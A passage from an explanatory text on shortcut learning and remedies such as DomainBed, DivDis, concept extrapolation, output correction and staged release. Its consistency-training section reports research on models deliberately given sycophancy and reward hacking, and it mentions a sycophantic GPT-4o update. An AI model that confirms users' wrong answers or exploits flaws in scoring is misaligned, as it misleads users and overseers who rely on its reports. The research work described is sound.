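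Larger experiments were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several environments. The paper compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, always keeping one environment for the test, and trained 45,900 networks in total. When each method's settings were chosen using data like the training data, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best alternative 67.2%, and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%.

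Results on the coloured digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. Averaged over the environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% when they chose settings using held-out training data and 70.2% when they used labelled data from the test environment. Ordinary training rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore help, but finding the right settings required labels from the test environment, which was supposed to be unseen.

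DomainBed is a fair test of whether these methods help in general, but a weaker test of whether they remove shortcuts. Several of its datasets require a model trained on photographs to recognise cartoons or sketches, and it may fail without relying on any particular shortcut. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, report that later comparisons also found no single method that beat ordinary training on every kind of dataset. They trained a system to choose among five methods based on a dataset's properties, such as its size and the strength of its spurious correlation. Its choices gave lower worst-group error than using any one method throughout, but in the main experiments the system needed labels for the suspected feature.

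### What pooled data cannot reveal

Many datasets do not record where each example came from, so researchers have tried to infer the environments from the inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example has two explanations of the same data. The numbers show how often each feature indicates the right label:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
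|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is stable: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is stable: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical under both explanations, including how often the two features are right together, so no algorithm that receives only these data can tell which feature is stable, however many examples there are. The general theorem is that any such dataset could also have come from another process with different stable features.

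Some methods do well on benchmarks without environment labels. Many first train an ordinary model, then treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to a shortcut. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, one such method reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. This method assumes that the first model relies on the shortcut, and its settings were still chosen using group labels.

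Lin and colleagues tested what happens when this kind of assumption is wrong. A method that infers the environments from a first model's behaviour scored 67.2% on new digits when shape was the stable feature, but 17.8% when colour was. With the true environment labels, invariant risk minimisation scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

The information needed to remove a shortcut can be easy to obtain. Lin and colleagues use details that often already accompany the data, such as the date or place of each observation. One part of their method uses only these details to divide the examples into environments, looking for the division in which the model's features are least stable. Another part trains the model to use features that remain stable across those environments. A hospital could supply the date and the type of scanner with almost no effort. But if the shortcut works equally well on every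 date and every scanner, these details cannot expose it.

### Asking a person to choose

Instead of labelling all the data, developers can train several candidate models and ask a person which one is right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It needs a collection of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, such as photographs that include cows in deserts. A single network has several output layers, or heads, and each head must give the right answers on the training data. The heads also learn to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled inputs. The objective is

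Σ loss of each head + λ₁ × Σ mutual information between each pair of heads + λ₂ × Σ penalty on each head

The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. If two heads each answer "cow" half the time, it is one bit when they always agree and also when they always disagree, because either head's answer then determines the other's. It is zero when they agree on a random half of the inputs. Simply rewarding disagreement could produce a second head that used the same feature as the first and reversed its answers.

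A person then labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right. If one head recognises animals and the other backgrounds, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy improved by more than 15% when they chose the settings without labels for the background. In tasks where the shortcut predicted every training label, DivDis with four labels from the new conditions did better than two methods that further trained a model on 128 labels.

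The labels take little effort to collect, but the method depends on the unlabelled inputs. If every cow in those inputs also stands on grass, nothing in the data will make one head recognise animals and the other recognise grass. Two heads may also be too few. In the example of stars and moons, one head could learn position and the other the number of white pixels, so neither would use shape.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more general approach called concept extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues describe it in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general context. For instance, an AI trained on data about adults would have to work out how its goals apply to children.

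*CoinRun* reports a test of the idea in the video game where agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. The new agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, but received no reward information there. The algorithm compared these levels with what had earned reward in training and produced two candidate rewards. One bit of extra information then identified the intended one. The resulting agent turned back for the coin in a situation where an ordinary agent stayed stuck at the end.

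A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two rewards without using that bit. This is a sensible compromise if the agent can achieve both goals. If one goal rules out the other, the agent will pursue whichever offers more reward, which may be the wrong one.

It is unclear how far the approach extends beyond games. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses whether a concept has only one correct extrapolation and whether the project is possible at all. A person also has to understand the candidates well enough to choose between them, which is easy for a coin and a wall but may be impossible when an AI answers questions that nobody can check.

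### More varied training data

Developers who know which correlation to break can often break it in the training data. In CoinRun, even a few levels with the coin moved from its usual position helped. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

Developers can vary a simulated game at almost no cost, but photographing cows on beaches is expensive, so they more often alter existing images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, because a model trained on images with random colours can no longer depend on colour. Developers have to choose alterations that disrupt the shortcut but leave the intended feature intact. Random colours would be a mistake in a skin-cancer system, since the colour of a mole is part of the diagnosis.

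### Instructions and further training for language models

A developer can simply tell a language model which features to ignore. Sakib and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose reading of hospital notes changed with the word for the patient's gender. They tried three instructions, and also a correction that changes the model's output without retraining it:

| Remedy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Net gain in right answers |
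|---|---|---|---|
| "Use only clinical findings" | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| "Be objective and neutral" | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| "Reason step by step" | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Correction of the output | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

The instructions are paraphrased here. Every instruction did more harm than good. The model's right answers far outnumbered its wrong ones, so getting even 3% of the right ones wrong cancelled the gains. These results are for one small model, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

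The correction compares the answer the model favours in an early layer with the one it favours in the last. If the two agree and the preference has grown, the method strengthens that preference. If the preference is for "yes" and has not grown enough, the method pushes against it. Otherwise it leaves the answer alone. The method works without anyone naming the spurious feature, though the researchers used labelled examples to choose its two settings. With the correction, changing the gender word altered the answer about hypertension in 38.0% of cases instead of 53.5%, and the answer about diabetes in 21.5% instead of 35.1%, so the dependency is smaller but still large.

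Another inexpensive remedy is to train a language model on its own answers, which requires few or no human labels. In this method, called consistency training, the model learns to respond similarly when developers reword a question or sample several answers to it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to have a fault.

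One fault was sycophancy. The researchers trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. A model could fit these examples equally well by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with the user. When users later proposed wrong answers, the faulty models confirmed those too.

All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Depending on the method, it fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. The same methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the best two did so in 80% of runs. They had almost no overall effect on spurious correlations, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

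Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that come and go when the wording changes, but reinforces stable ones. They also prove that when a method generates several answers and trains on the one with the highest score, it makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always get the highest scores. Choosing the best of three then gives a sycophantic answer whenever at least one of the three is sycophantic, which happens 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. If sycophantic answers always get the lowest scores, one is chosen only when all three are sycophantic, which happens 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time.

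In the experiments, much of the improvement on reward hacking came from training on the model's own answers, even without selecting among them. Selecting and revising answers contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Whether a model agrees with itself does not show which of two rules its developers intended, but the penalty for needless web searches described earlier added a judgement about whether each search was necessary.

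### Limited release and monitoring

When developers cannot find or remove a shortcut, they can limit the damage by releasing the system to a few users first. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a day and a shortcut causes one serious error in every 1,000 cases. If the developers need five days to notice the errors and withdraw the system, a full release causes 500 errors, while a release to 1% of users causes five.

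A small release also provides less evidence. With 1,000 cases a day, there is a 37% chance of seeing no serious error on the first day. The users have to be varied, since a shortcut may work at one hospital and fail at another. Five errors may not be enough to show a pattern, so the developers may need a longer trial before expanding the release.

A safer trial runs the system on real cases without acting on its answers. Google's breast-screening trial in London did this and revealed the outdated recall threshold before it could affect anyone's care. By contrast, OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o reached users before the company recognised the problem. The London trial did require hospitals to provide scans and staff time for a system that was not yet helping anyone.

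After release, somebody has to keep checking the system's answers against what really happened. This can be slow, since doctors may not discover a missed cancer for years. Staff can review a random sample instead of choosing cases by the system's confidence, and add cases from groups that are rare in the training data.

Withdrawing a system or sending some cases to a person leaves the shortcut in the model. But the errors staff find are examples where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. If these examples have the right labels, developers can use them to retrain the model's last layer or choose between candidate models.
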